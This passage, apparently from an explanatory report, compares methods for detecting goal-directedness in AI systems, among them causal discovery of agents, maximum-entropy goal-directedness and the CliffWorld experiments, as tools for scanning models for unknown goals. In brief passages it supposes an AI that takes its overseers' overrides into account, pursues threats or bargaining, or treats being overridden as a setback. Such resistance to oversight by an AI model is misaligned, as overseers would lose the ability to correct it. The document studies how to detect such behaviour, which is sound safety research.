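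Algorithm 2 would not report this chain either. It would show an agent selecting content for the sake of predicted clicks, which is true but leaves out the users' opinions. To find the opinions, the tester would have to return to the mechanised graph from Algorithm 1. The example also shows why a response between mechanisms is not enough to identify a decision. The rule for predicting clicks responds to how people react, but it would do so even if the predictions had no effect on anything, so the arrow is not terminal.

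In another example, a human can override an agent's choices. The agent's best policy depends on when the human overrides them, so Algorithm 1 draws an arrow from the override mechanism to the policy. Such an arrow could interest testers who want to know whether a system takes its overseers into account.

The actor-critic example has two agents. Actor-critic systems are a standard design in reinforcement learning, the training of AI systems by reward. The critic estimates the reward that each action would bring, and the actor uses these estimates to choose an action. Suppose the critic's estimates are 3 for one action and 5 for another. The actor takes the second action, and its utility is the critic's estimate, 5. If the reward turns out to be 4, the critic's error is 1, and the critic's utility is minus the square of that error, or −1.

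Suppose the tester changes what the actions do to the world but holds the critic's estimates fixed. The actor behaves as before, because the estimates it relies on have not changed. If she instead holds the actor fixed and lets the critic adapt, the critic revises its estimates. Because their mechanisms respond to different things, the algorithms identify two agents: the actor, which seeks high estimates, and the critic, which seeks accurate ones.

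This corrects an error that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out. If a modeller leaves out that the actor is an agent, the usual analysis implies that the system is not trying to influence the world or its reward, although in any practical sense it is. But the correct graph could also mislead a tester who looked at each agent separately. One agent pursues high estimates and the other pursues accurate ones, and neither goal sounds worrying, so the tester might not notice that the pair is learning to pursue reward. Kenton and colleagues say that detecting this would require a concept of incentives for several agents together, which they do not supply. A coarser graph of the system, with fewer variables, contains a single agent that does have an incentive to influence its reward.

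Two further examples violate Assumption 1, and the algorithms fail on both. In one, a human and a robot have the same utility, but the human knows her preferences while the robot has to infer them from what she does. Algorithm 2 groups decisions by the utilities they serve, so it reports the human and the robot as one agent.

In the other failure, the algorithms miss an agent. Two agents each make a choice that affects the other, but one agent's choice has no downstream effect on that agent's own utility. The agent can influence its utility only because the other adapts to its policy. The algorithms label both its decision and its utility as chance variables. A protection racket is similar. The racketeer earns nothing by breaking a shopkeeper's windows, but he profits from a known policy of breaking the windows of people who don't pay. If the tester holds the shopkeeper's policy fixed, as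 Algorithm 1 requires, the racketeer has no reason to respond to anything. This gap is worrying for AI safety because threats and bargaining are among the behaviours testers most want to find.

### What if the policy can no longer change?

Many AI systems stop learning when training ends, and by this definition the finished policy is generally not an agent. Kenton and colleagues do count the training process as an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

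They give the same answer for a thermostat. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Everitt extends this to reflexes in a discussion of Kenton and colleagues' online summary. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so in his view it reflects "an agentic decision by evolution". By the same reasoning, a plug that a mason cut to fit a pipe is part of an agent, unlike a rock that happens to fit.

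This is awkward for scanning a finished model. Anyone who treats the model as a fixed policy knows before running any experiments that it will not count as an agent. That result would also not be reassuring, since a chess program with fixed weights can beat almost anyone.

Alternatively, she could include the training process and retrain the model under altered conditions. This would be expensive, and it might identify the wrong goal. Suppose the trainers always put the cheese on the right, and the mouse learned simply to go right. If the tester repeats the training with the cheese on the left, she gets a mouse that goes left, and she correctly concludes that the training process selects for getting cheese. But she wanted to know about the original mouse, which goes right wherever the cheese is. The most common worry about unintended goals is that a finished model may pursue something other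 than what its training rewarded.

The definition works better for systems that are trained continually. If a company keeps retraining a recommender on new user data, the process that adapts the policy is part of what the company has deployed. Kenton and colleagues also have a point that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. To learn why a thermostat keeps a room warm, for example, it helps to ask about its designer.

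AI agents that write programs now produce the same division between a fixed policy and its creator. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers freeze such a program and run it without the agent that wrote it, under changed conditions, such as an action having a different effect. If the program keeps less than half of its performance, the researchers call the agent back without any hint about the change and score the revised program. By the causal definition, the frozen program is not an agent, but the program and its author together may be, so a deployed system of this kind can count as an agent only if something calls the author back.

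Whether a system adapts also depends on how long the tester waits. Everitt, Matt MacDermott and several of their colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest making the same change over different timescales and measuring how quickly and how well the system adapts. For example, a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. Everitt calls systems "proper agents" if they adapt by themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from design, training or evolution. Proper agents are closer to what a scan of a finished model would need to find, though he describes his thoughts on them as half-developed.

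### Does a language model adapt its policy to its prompt?

A language model's behaviour can change a lot while its weights stay the same. Suppose a user tells it that a certain command now deletes files instead of copying them, and it stops using the command. Whether the model has adapted its policy depends on how we define the policy. It hasn't if the policy is the complete mapping from prompts to replies, which covers prompts both with and without the warning, but it has if the policy is how the model carries out the task once it has the warning.

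The mouse example raises the same difficulty. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2022 paper, object that the same system can pass or fail Kenton and colleagues' test depending on which variables the tester labels as mechanisms. In their version, the mouse sees the cheese before moving. If the cheese's location is an ordinary variable, the mouse's rule is "go to the cheese" wherever the cheese is. If the location is a mechanism, the rule changes from "go right" to "go left" when the cheese moves. The mouse's moves and the causal structure are the same in both descriptions, but the algorithms find an agent only if the tester has labelled some variables as mechanisms, and the 2022 paper leaves open what makes a variable a mechanism.

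Ryan Carey, another researcher who works on causal models of incentives, makes a related criticism in the discussion of the summary by Kenton and colleagues. To apply the definition to a physical system, one has to know what counts as a policy or as a representation of how actions influence the world. He asks whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from representing a desire to save its queen. He doubts that such questions have objectively right answers and thinks the definition mainly shows how hard it is to identify agents.

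Everitt agrees that the method relies on this division of variables, but replies that repetition supplies a natural one. An appendix to the 2022 paper illustrates this with a program that repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward each time. Its policy in round two depends on what it chose and received in round one. If the modeller leaves out the individual events of round one and merges the two rounds, how rewards depend on choices becomes a mechanism with an arrow to the policy. This division treats whatever stays the same across rounds as a mechanism and whatever varies between them as an ordinary variable.

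This answer works well when it is clear what counts as a round. For the mouse that can see, the location of the cheese is an ordinary variable if the cheese moves before every run, and a mechanism if it stays put for a thousand runs. The tester still has to choose, but she can state her choice. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026), a more recent attempt to define agency through interventions, explicitly includes such choices in the experimental specification, including the boundary of the system and the period over which interventions act.

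Rounds also suggest a way to test a language model without retraining it. The model attempts a task many times within one long prompt, which keeps a record of earlier attempts and their results. Its policy is what it does on the next attempt, given this record. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) uses the same definition and notes that the policy changes as the record grows, while the weights stay fixed. The tester could then change what the actions do in every attempt and see whether the model's later attempts change in response. Under this test, changing behavior in response to the prompt counts as adaptation. MacDermott and colleagues also count it. They put language models on the highest of Dennett's four levels of adaptation, partly because people can teach the models things in the prompt.

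Some evidence suggests that models would respond to consequences. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave language models a numerical reward after each answer and included all earlier answers and rewards in the next prompt. The answers improved as this record grew, and the researchers compare this to reinforcement learning. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* disputes the comparison for prompts that contain only the raw attempts and their rewards. Its full title describes this kind of learning as closer to ordinary learning from examples in a prompt. If a model mostly copies earlier attempts, a change in its behaviour does not show that it responds to consequences. A tester could check by swapping the rewards between attempts while keeping the attempts the same.

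*Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) includes an experiment with this kind of control, although it tests predictions rather than choices. The researchers reassigned the effects of actions on a database but kept the actions' names. A model then had to predict the changes each action would make from examples in its context. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.378 with 16 examples to 0.604 with 64, so the examples could partly override what the model had already learned about the actions. An agent that adapts its policy needs this kind of knowledge, but it must also use that knowledge to decide what to do.

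Even clear evidence of such use would not be enough for a scan. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the reward came from the prompting procedure, so the improvement shows that a model can pursue a goal it is given. To find a goal the model already had, the tester would have to vary consequences that nobody had asked it to care about and see whether its behaviour changed.

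## Can maximum-entropy goal-directedness find a goal nobody specified?

MacDermott and colleagues search for the utility function that best predicts a system's behaviour, and they measure goal-directedness by how good that prediction is. They call this measure maximum-entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Like Orseau and colleagues, they build on Dennett's intentional stance, but they compare a goal's predictions with pure chance instead of with a device's predictions, and they report a score in nats instead of choosing between "agent" and "device". Their method for unknown goals builds on their method for known ones, so it helps to start with known goals.

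### Scoring a known goal

To test whether "it wants cheese" predicts a mouse's moves, a tester must first decide what a mouse that wants cheese would do. MacDermott and colleagues make a separate prediction for every level of success, because a single mistake would refute the claim that the mouse always takes the best action. For each average utility that some policy can reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it. That policy is exactly as good at getting cheese as the level requires and has no other regular habits.

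Entropy measures how random a policy is. It is the average of −ln p over the policy's actions, where p is the probability the policy gives to each action. In the first mouse example, where getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, a mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side has an average utility of 0.6. So does a mouse that always goes for cheese on the left but goes for cheese on the right only 60% of the time. The first policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats and the second 0.34. The first is the most random policy with an average utility of 0.6. The second mouse is more reliable when the cheese is on the left, which a liking for cheese doesn't explain.

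For a single choice, the most random policies take each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of the action). These policies are called soft-optimal. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly the policy favours better actions. At β = 0 the policy chooses uniformly at random, and as β goes to infinity it takes only the best actions. A negative β favours worse actions. For the mouse, the probability of heading for the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

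MEG is the average advantage over chance of the best of these predictions:

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( ln π_β(action | situation) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's real policy, π_β is the soft-optimal policy with parameter β, and n is the number of available actions. The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

For the 80% mouse, the best prediction has β = ln 2. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for chance, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69 nats. These scores equal the evidence per run in the earlier comparison of cheese-seeking with chance.

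The lopsided mouse also scores 0.19, because MEG for a known goal depends on the policy only through its average utility. The best-fitting soft-optimal policy always has the same average utility as the real one, and the score is how far the soft-optimal policy's entropy falls below that of choosing purely at random. So the score is high when achieving that average utility leaves little room for randomness.

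A tester who has recorded runs but not the policy itself can estimate MEG by averaging over the runs. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but that is true only if β is fixed beforehand. A mouse that chooses its direction by tossing a coin has a MEG of zero, but if β is fitted to ten of its runs, the estimate is positive unless the mouse went toward the cheese exactly five times.

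### Scale, sign and influence

Utility functions have no natural unit. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the standard result that a person's preferences fix a utility function u only up to a change to au + b, where a is positive. A measure that changed when someone doubled all the utilities would therefore be arbitrary. Doubling them leaves MEG unchanged because the best β halves.

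The problem arises when researchers fix β at 1, as they often do in inverse reinforcement learning. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time would then score 0.17 nats, better than chance, if reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If those values were doubled, the same behaviour would score −0.13 nats, worse than chance.

MEG also stays the same when a is negative, which goes further than the standard result. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as the one that runs towards it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the policy's performance is an accident. This is mostly an advantage for a scan, since a tester who suspects a recommender of making its users angrier would also notice if it was systematically calming them down. But she would have to look at the sign of β to tell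 which it was doing. Multiplying the score by that sign would give avoidance a negative score, an option MacDermott and colleagues mention but do not adopt. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), a later paper by Tom Everitt and others, does use a scale on which worse-than-random performance is negative.

The score is never below zero, because pure chance is always one of the available predictions. Its upper bound is the sum of ln n over all decisions, which is 0.69 nats for the mouse and 27.7 for 20 steps with four directions. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal policy for the utility function, or the only worst one. If every outcome has the same utility, every policy scores zero, which rules out one of the trivial goals from the start of the report. Because the upper bound grows with the number of decisions, raw scores from tasks of different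 lengths are not comparable. A score of five nats would be impossible for a single choice among four actions but low for a hundred such choices.

A system can score zero without behaving randomly. A clockwork mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, which is no better than chance, so its score for cheese is zero even though its moves are completely predictable.

The last property is that a system scores zero for goals about anything it cannot affect. A barometer's needle tracks the weather closely, but moving the needle doesn't change the weather. Every policy for the needle therefore has the same average utility for any goal about the weather, and the most random of these policies is to move purely by chance. This property is valuable in a detector because many systems accurately track things they do not control, and a test based on correlation alone could mistake that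 tracking for pursuit of a goal.

### Leaving the goal open

To handle an unknown goal, MacDermott and colleagues compute MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest score. The tester can choose a class, such as all the functions that a neural network can represent, or name some target variables and allow every utility function of those variables.

If the target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the tester effectively has only three utility functions to consider: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care. The first two give the 80% mouse a score of 0.19 nats, and the third gives it zero. The unknown-goal score is therefore 0.19 nats, the same as when the tester knew the goal.

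Unlike the Bayesian method, MEG has no penalty for not knowing the goal, however large the class of utility functions. Adding functions to the class can raise the score but never lower it. The only protection against tailored goals is the choice of target variables, which are the variables the utility function may depend on. The paper mentions a penalty for complicated utility functions as an alternative. Without one, a score of 30 nats from a small class is much stronger evidence than the same score from a very flexible class.

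### How the search works

In a Markov decision process, the algorithm is called soft value iteration, and it works backwards from the last step, as an ordinary planner does. An ordinary planner values a situation by its best action, but soft value iteration uses (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × value), summed over the actions, which raises the value of situations with several good actions.

Suppose the mouse first chooses between two rooms and then between two bowls. Room A has cheese in one bowl, room B has cheese in both, and cheese is worth 1. An ordinary planner is indifferent between the rooms because it can get cheese in either. With β = 1, the soft value is ln(e + 1) = 1.31 for room A and ln(e + e) = 1.69 for room B, so the soft-optimal mouse enters room B with probability 0.59. Maximizing randomness favors room B because two of the three ways to get cheese lead through it.

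The search for an unknown goal repeats these steps:

1. Start with a utility network, a neural network that assigns a utility to each state, and some value of β.
2. Use soft value iteration to find the soft-optimal policy for that network and that β.
3. Compare the average utility of the real policy with that of the soft-optimal one. If the real policy does better, raise β; if it does worse, lower β.
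4. Adjust the network so that it gives more utility to states that the real policy visits more often than the soft-optimal one, and less to states it visits less often.
5. Go back to step 2 until the score stops improving.

When the goal is known, the tester skips step 4. For the 80% mouse, the real average utility is 0.6. If β starts at 0 and changes by the full difference each time, it moves to 0.60, then 0.66, then 0.68, and settles at 0.69. For a perfect mouse, β would grow forever, but the score would approach 0.69 nats.

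The printed pseudocode for step 4 mistakenly updates the network's parameters from β instead of from their previous values. The formula for this step also lacks a factor of β. This omission changes only the size of the updates while β is positive, but it would move the search in the wrong direction if β became negative.

With a known goal, the score has a single peak as β varies, so the search will find it. When a neural network represents the utility function, there may be many peaks, and the search can stop at a low one. The search therefore returns a lower bound on MEG. A high score shows that some utility function in the class predicts the behaviour at least this well, but a low score may mean either that no function in the class predicts it well or that the search missed one that does. Repeating the search from different starting points helps, and the tester should keep the highest result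 because each run gives a valid lower bound.

The tester must also be able to run different policies in the system's environment, because the comparison in steps 3 and 4 depends on what would happen there under a soft-optimal policy.

### Looking at tomorrow to find goals about next week

MacDermott and colleagues prove the pseudo-terminal goals theorem, which can let a tester look for a long-term goal without waiting for its results to appear. Suppose every connection between a system's decisions and a later variable runs through a set of earlier variables. Then the system's MEG for the earlier variables is at least as high as its MEG for the later one. In their words, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow".

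The proof translates one goal into the other. Suppose a food hopper will open next week with probability 0.9 if the mouse presses a plate today, and with probability 0.1 if it doesn't. Valuing an open hopper at 1 is equivalent to valuing a pressed plate at 0.9 and an unpressed one at 0.1, because every policy has the same average utility under both goals. The two goals therefore have the same soft-optimal policies and predict the mouse equally well. The tester's search covers all utility functions of the plate, so it includes the translated goal.

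The condition about connections is easy to violate. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats for cheese but zero for its own position, because it goes left half the time and right half the time. The mouse's decision affects whether it gets the cheese through its position, but the two are also connected through the cheese's location, which affects both. If the tester uses the position and the location together as target variables, the score is 0.69 again. In a realistic test, she would need to include every route by which today's actions could affect next week, and a system that used a route she left out could score low.

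The theorem also doesn't hold in reverse, so a high score for tomorrow's variables doesn't imply a goal about next week. The clockwork mouse that always goes left, for example, scores 0.69 for its position and zero for cheese. Including more variables as a precaution can bring back the problem of tailored goals, because a sufficiently detailed description of tomorrow amounts to a record of the system's own actions.

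### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, but the rest of the top row is a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one extra square up. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. For the unknown-goal score, they used a utility network with one hidden layer of 256 units. It could assign a utility to any square, but that utility could not depend on the agent's actions.

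In the first experiment, the agent followed a good policy but took some of its actions at random. These are some of the results, in nats:

| Share of random actions | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the behaviour becomes random. This is the most encouraging result for a scan, because it shows that a network with 256 hidden units did not find a convincing goal in near-random movement. (The known-goal score rises slightly at the end. Because the score is unsigned, this could mean that the policy had begun to do worse than chance, but such small numbers may not mean anything.)

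With 10% random actions, the gap between the columns is more than 20 nats, meaning that some utility function predicts the agent that much better than the real reward does. A likely reason is that soft-optimal policies make fewer mistakes where mistakes lose more reward, while this agent slipped just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. With the real reward, β has to be low to account for the slips beside the cliff, and a low β predicts little about the agent's otherwise consistent behaviour. The search can select utility functions for which those slips lower utility less.

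In the second experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy without random actions. The experimenters extended the goal from one square to as many as four, along the top row and down the last column.

| Squares in the goal region | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

According to the paper, the known-goal score falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The score does fall for up to three squares, but it then rises from 16.8 to 18.9, and the paper does not explain why.

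The unknown-goal score stays high because the search finds a narrower goal than the real one. The optimal agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal region, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its behavior better than one that rewards the whole region. In a smaller example, a mouse chooses among four doors with cheese behind the first two, and always takes the first. The goal "get cheese" can at best predict each of the first two doors with probability 1/2, which gives a score of 0.69 nats. The goal "go through the first door" predicts every move and scores 1.39 nats.

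This does no harm if the tester only wants to know whether a system has some goal. It matters if she goes on to read the utility network as a description of what the system wants. If she locked the first door, the mouse would take the second, and the narrower goal would not have predicted this. Inverse reinforcement learning has long had the same difficulty. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, explains that infinitely many reward functions could account for the same behaviour. MEG selects the one that predicts the behaviour best, which on a fixed set of situations will often be the narrowest goal that fits.

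With a single goal square, the unknown-goal score is 34.3, lower than the known-goal score of 37.8. If the network can represent the real reward, that reward is one of the functions being searched, so the true maximum should be at least 37.8. A network of this size can presumably represent a reward with only three values on 40 squares. The search therefore seems to have missed the maximum by at least 3.5 nats on average, even in this tiny world. Part of the shortfall may come from reporting the mean of several runs instead of the highest.

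The results of the two experiments are also hard to reconcile. An optimal agent with one goal square scores 37.8 for the known goal, while one that acts randomly 10% of the time scores 2.4, a fall of 94%. If the agent has four directions and the random moves are spread evenly over them, it still takes its chosen action 92.5% of the time. The best possible prediction would gain 1.04 nats per step over chance instead of 1.39, a fall of only a quarter. The unknown-goal score also falls by about a quarter, from 34.3 to 26.1. Damaging slips beside the cliff could explain some of the steeper fall in the known-goal score, but the two experiments may also have used different settings. The paper gives neither the number of steps nor any discounting of later rewards, and refers readers to its code for such details. Until someone checks the settings, it would be unwise to quote the fall from 37.8 to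 2.4 as the effect of a little noise.

A more important gap is that every agent in these experiments had a goal, apart from the noise. None was like the wall-following triangle of Orseau and colleagues, which moved in a regular way without heading anywhere. The experiments therefore show that MEG can distinguish purposeful movement from random movement in a small grid, but they do not test whether it can distinguish purposeful movement from reflexive movement.

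### Other measures since 2024

Xu and Rivera, whose measure appeared shortly after MEG, train a classifier to recognise policies that are near-optimal for randomly drawn rewards, which avoids the search for a best utility function. In one experiment they generated 10,000 small worlds, each with 10 states and four actions, solved half of them and gave the other half random policies. The most useful feature for telling the two kinds of policy apart was whether they took actions that left them in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed did this less and kept more states within reach. This feature takes little computation, but it could mislead in a world like CliffWorld, where the best policy stays at the goal after reaching it.

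Work on language models has mostly gone back to goals that the tester supplies. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a given task with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. This separates lack of ability from lack of motivation, which MEG combines. If a mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, MEG is 0.19 nats whether the mouse has a poor sense of smell or doesn't care very much. On the 2025 paper's scale, the mouse with the poor sense of smell could get the full score of 1 for doing its best. But the tester has to know both the goal and the relevant abilities, so the method is of little use when scanning for unknown goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) discusses MEG as related work, but it also starts from a known goal and measures how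 far an agent's moves in a gridworld depart from the optimal policy.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a goal-directed system would treat being overridden by humans as a setback, whatever its goal, and it cites measures such as MEG to show that "goal-directed" has a precise meaning. It also uses them to answer the objection that goals are only the observer's interpretation. These measures make the interpretation explicit, because the score is always relative to stated candidate goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues instead that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommends studying how it emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. For MEG, the disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because two testers who choose the same target variables, class of utility functions and situations should get the same score unless the search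 fails. MEG does not determine which of these they should choose.

No one seems to have published a replication of the CliffWorld results or a version of the unknown-goal search for a much larger system. MacDermott and colleagues proposed two extensions, neither of which appears to have been carried out. One would compute MEG under interventions, which would bring it closer to the method of Kenton and colleagues and might distinguish the mouse that wants cheese from the mouse that wants the first door. The other would let the utility function depend on a neural network's hidden states, so that a tester could look for goals about things the network represents internally, not only about variables she had thought to measure.

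## How much must the tester still specify in advance?

None of the three methods requires the tester to know a system's goal, but she still has to specify a good deal else in advance for each one.

| What the tester supplies | Bayesian comparison | Causal discovery | MEG with an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Its boundary, inputs and outputs | A list of variables, without saying which are decisions | The variables that count as its decisions |
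| Possible goals | A set of goals with prior weights | None, as long as the list includes what the system is after | Target variables or a class of utility functions |
| Other explanations | A class of devices with prior weights | None | None (the comparison is always with chance) |
| Labels | None | Which variables are mechanisms | None |
| The environment | A model in which she can work out the best actions | The power to change every mechanism and wait for the system to adapt | The power to run other policies in it |
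| Behaviour | One record | Settled behaviour under every change | The policy itself, or recorded runs |

The Bayesian method requires the least access, since one recording is enough, but the most prior beliefs, because the tester must assign weights to goals and devices before she sees anything. She need not know the environment perfectly, since Orseau and colleagues allow for an agent that starts with several possible environments in mind and learns which one it is in. Causal discovery requires the most access, because the tester must be able to change how every variable in the system's world depends on the others, but she assigns no weights. MEG falls somewhere between the two.

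### What happens when a variable is missing?

Kenton and colleagues point out that whether their algorithms label a variable as a decision, a utility or a chance variable depends on what else is in the model. In the example of the mouse on the icy floor, suppose the tester records the mouse's direction and position but leaves out the cheese, which is usually on the right. The mouse still changes direction when the floor becomes slippery enough, so the tester draws an arrow from the ice to the mouse's decision rule. If the model included the cheese, she could hand it out at random and show that the mouse valued its position only as a means to the cheese. Without the cheese, the model has nothing downstream of the position for her to cut, so the arrow counts as terminal and she concludes that the mouse wants to be in the right-hand square. In general, if the true utility is missing from the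 model, its direct causes look like utilities.

Leaving out the decision shifts the labels the opposite way. If the tester records the position and the cheese but not the direction, the position looks like the decision.

An appendix to the same paper shows both effects with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the reading is either correct or not. If the modeller includes all three variables, the blueprint is identified as a decision and the correct reading as its utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer itself is identified as a decision, made for the sake of correct readings. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the designer appears to want a particular kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues consider all three results reasonable, and they are if one knows about the designer. A tester who didn't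 know could easily take the second result to mean that the thermometer is an agent.

These mistakes are fairly mild for a scan, because the algorithms still report an agent somewhere near the right place. They miss it entirely only if the list contains nothing the agent is trying to influence.

The tester must also know how to measure and set both each variable on the list and that variable's mechanism. This excludes many things that an AI system's goals might involve. A company can survey its users' opinions, for example, but it has no clean way to set them. The variables must be logically independent, so "the mouse is on the left" and "the mouse is on the right" can't both be on the list, because nobody can set both to "yes". The level of detail in the list may also affect whether the algorithms find an agent.

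For MEG, the choice of target variables can push the score to either extreme. A deterministic language model scored against its own text reaches the upper extreme, though MacDermott and colleagues say this test would not be very insightful. Suppose a model picks each token (a short piece of text) from 100,000 possibilities and always picks the one to which it assigns the highest probability. Each token then contributes ln 100,000, or about 11.5 nats, and a reply of 100 tokens scores about 1,150 nats whether it is a legal brief or gibberish. If the model picks its tokens with some randomness, the best utility function sets the utility of each choice to the logarithm of its probability, so the score measures how predictable the text is and, as in the deterministic case, gives no information about a goal.

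If the tester leaves out the variable that the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. A recommender that steadily makes its users lonelier could score close to zero if the tester records only their political opinions. Recording the right variable too coarsely can have the same effect. Suppose a controller keeps a room within half a degree of 20°, and the tester records only whether the room is above or below 20°. The room is above 20° half the time, as it might be if the heater switched on and off at random, so the controller scores zero. If the tester recorded the temperature in tenths of a degree, the controller would score highly.

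Leaving an instruction out of the target variables has the same effect as including the mouse's position but leaving out the cheese's location. A robot that always fetches whichever of two balls the user names could score zero if the only target variable is which ball it fetches. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend including the instruction among the target variables for such systems, even though the system can't influence it. They describe MEG as measuring the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a lack of evidence doesn't show that the system has no goal.

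### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a tester needs a further assumption to work out the simplest goal behind a system's behaviour, even if she has chosen her variables well and knows exactly what the system does in every situation.

To study how someone might infer a human's preferences, they model the human as a reward function (their term for a utility function) and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and so contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, so any pair of planner and reward function that produces this policy fits the evidence perfectly.

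It follows almost at once that every reward function is possible. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. A mouse that always goes to the cheese could be any of these:

- a good planner that wants cheese;
- a planner that always picks the worst option and wants to avoid cheese;
- a planner that follows a fixed habit and wants nothing;
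- a planner that looks one step ahead and wants to make exactly these moves.

Changing the environment does not distinguish a fixed planner whose goal is cheese from a fixed planner with no goal, because the two will behave alike in every experiment.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and their main argument is that this does not help:

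1. Anyone who has a program for a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes only a few more bits. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
2. The degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the policy. "Ignore the reward and do this" adds a short instruction to it, and so does "want exactly these moves". These pairs are therefore among the simplest.
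3. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex. (This seems plausible, because it also has to record which of the moves were mistakes.)
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes a few bits and leaves the policy unchanged. So even the reasonable pair has a rival of about the same length with exactly the opposite preferences.

The argument is only partly formal. A program's length depends on the computer language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that the claim is false in some contrived languages, such as one that uses the single character "0" for the reasonable pair and very long strings for all the others. What counts as a reasonable language is an open problem, so they offer grounds for their propositions about reasonable languages rather than strict proofs.

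The result concerns which goal a human has, but it also applies to the question of whether a system has a goal at all. "A fixed habit and no wants" describes a device. Simplicity alone therefore gives little reason to prefer "agent" to "device", which is consistent with the limit on the odds in the universal version of the Bayesian method.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which she can't get from observation. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must share some assumptions of this kind. Each of the three methods also has one:

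- Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best actions with some fixed probability and otherwise errs at random. Its errors are no rarer when they are costly.
- Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent responds optimally to every change the tester makes.
- MacDermott and colleagues assume that an agent's policy is soft-optimal, so errors become exponentially rarer as their cost rises.

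These assumptions and the restrictions on goals deal with most of the degenerate pairs. Orseau and colleagues put the fixed habit in a separate class, the devices, with its own prior. In causal discovery, a mouse with a fixed habit does not count as an agent because it does not adapt. A soft-optimal policy must depend on the utility function, which excludes a planner that ignores that function. The goal of making exactly these moves is not among the four balloons, and MEG excludes it if the target variables leave out the system's own actions.

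The reversed pair is harder to exclude. In MEG, a liking for cheese with a positive β and a dislike of cheese with a negative β give the same policy, and so the same score. The Bayesian method has the same ambiguity when there are only two directions, because it treats all error rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A mouse that always goes to the cheese could be seeking it without error, or trying to avoid it and erring every time. With four directions, the method makes the first reading more probable, because it assumes that errors are spread over the three wrong directions. The ambiguity matters little for detection, since the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese under both readings, but it matters a great deal if the tester wants to know whether a system is for or against something.

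The assumptions can also be false. People make systematic errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite work showing that such errors mislead methods that assume soft-optimal behaviour. Suppose a mouse wants the cheese but misjudges distance and always stops one square short. MEG would give a high score to the goal of reaching that square, so the tester would correctly conclude that the mouse has a goal but misidentify it. If the mouse wanted the cheese but couldn't stop turning right, she would miss the goal altogether. The CliffWorld agent that slipped as often beside the cliff as elsewhere may be a milder case.

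### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel and colleagues go further and argue that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference. They start with four conditions, largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and others: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that applying each condition requires a choice that the system itself does not determine.

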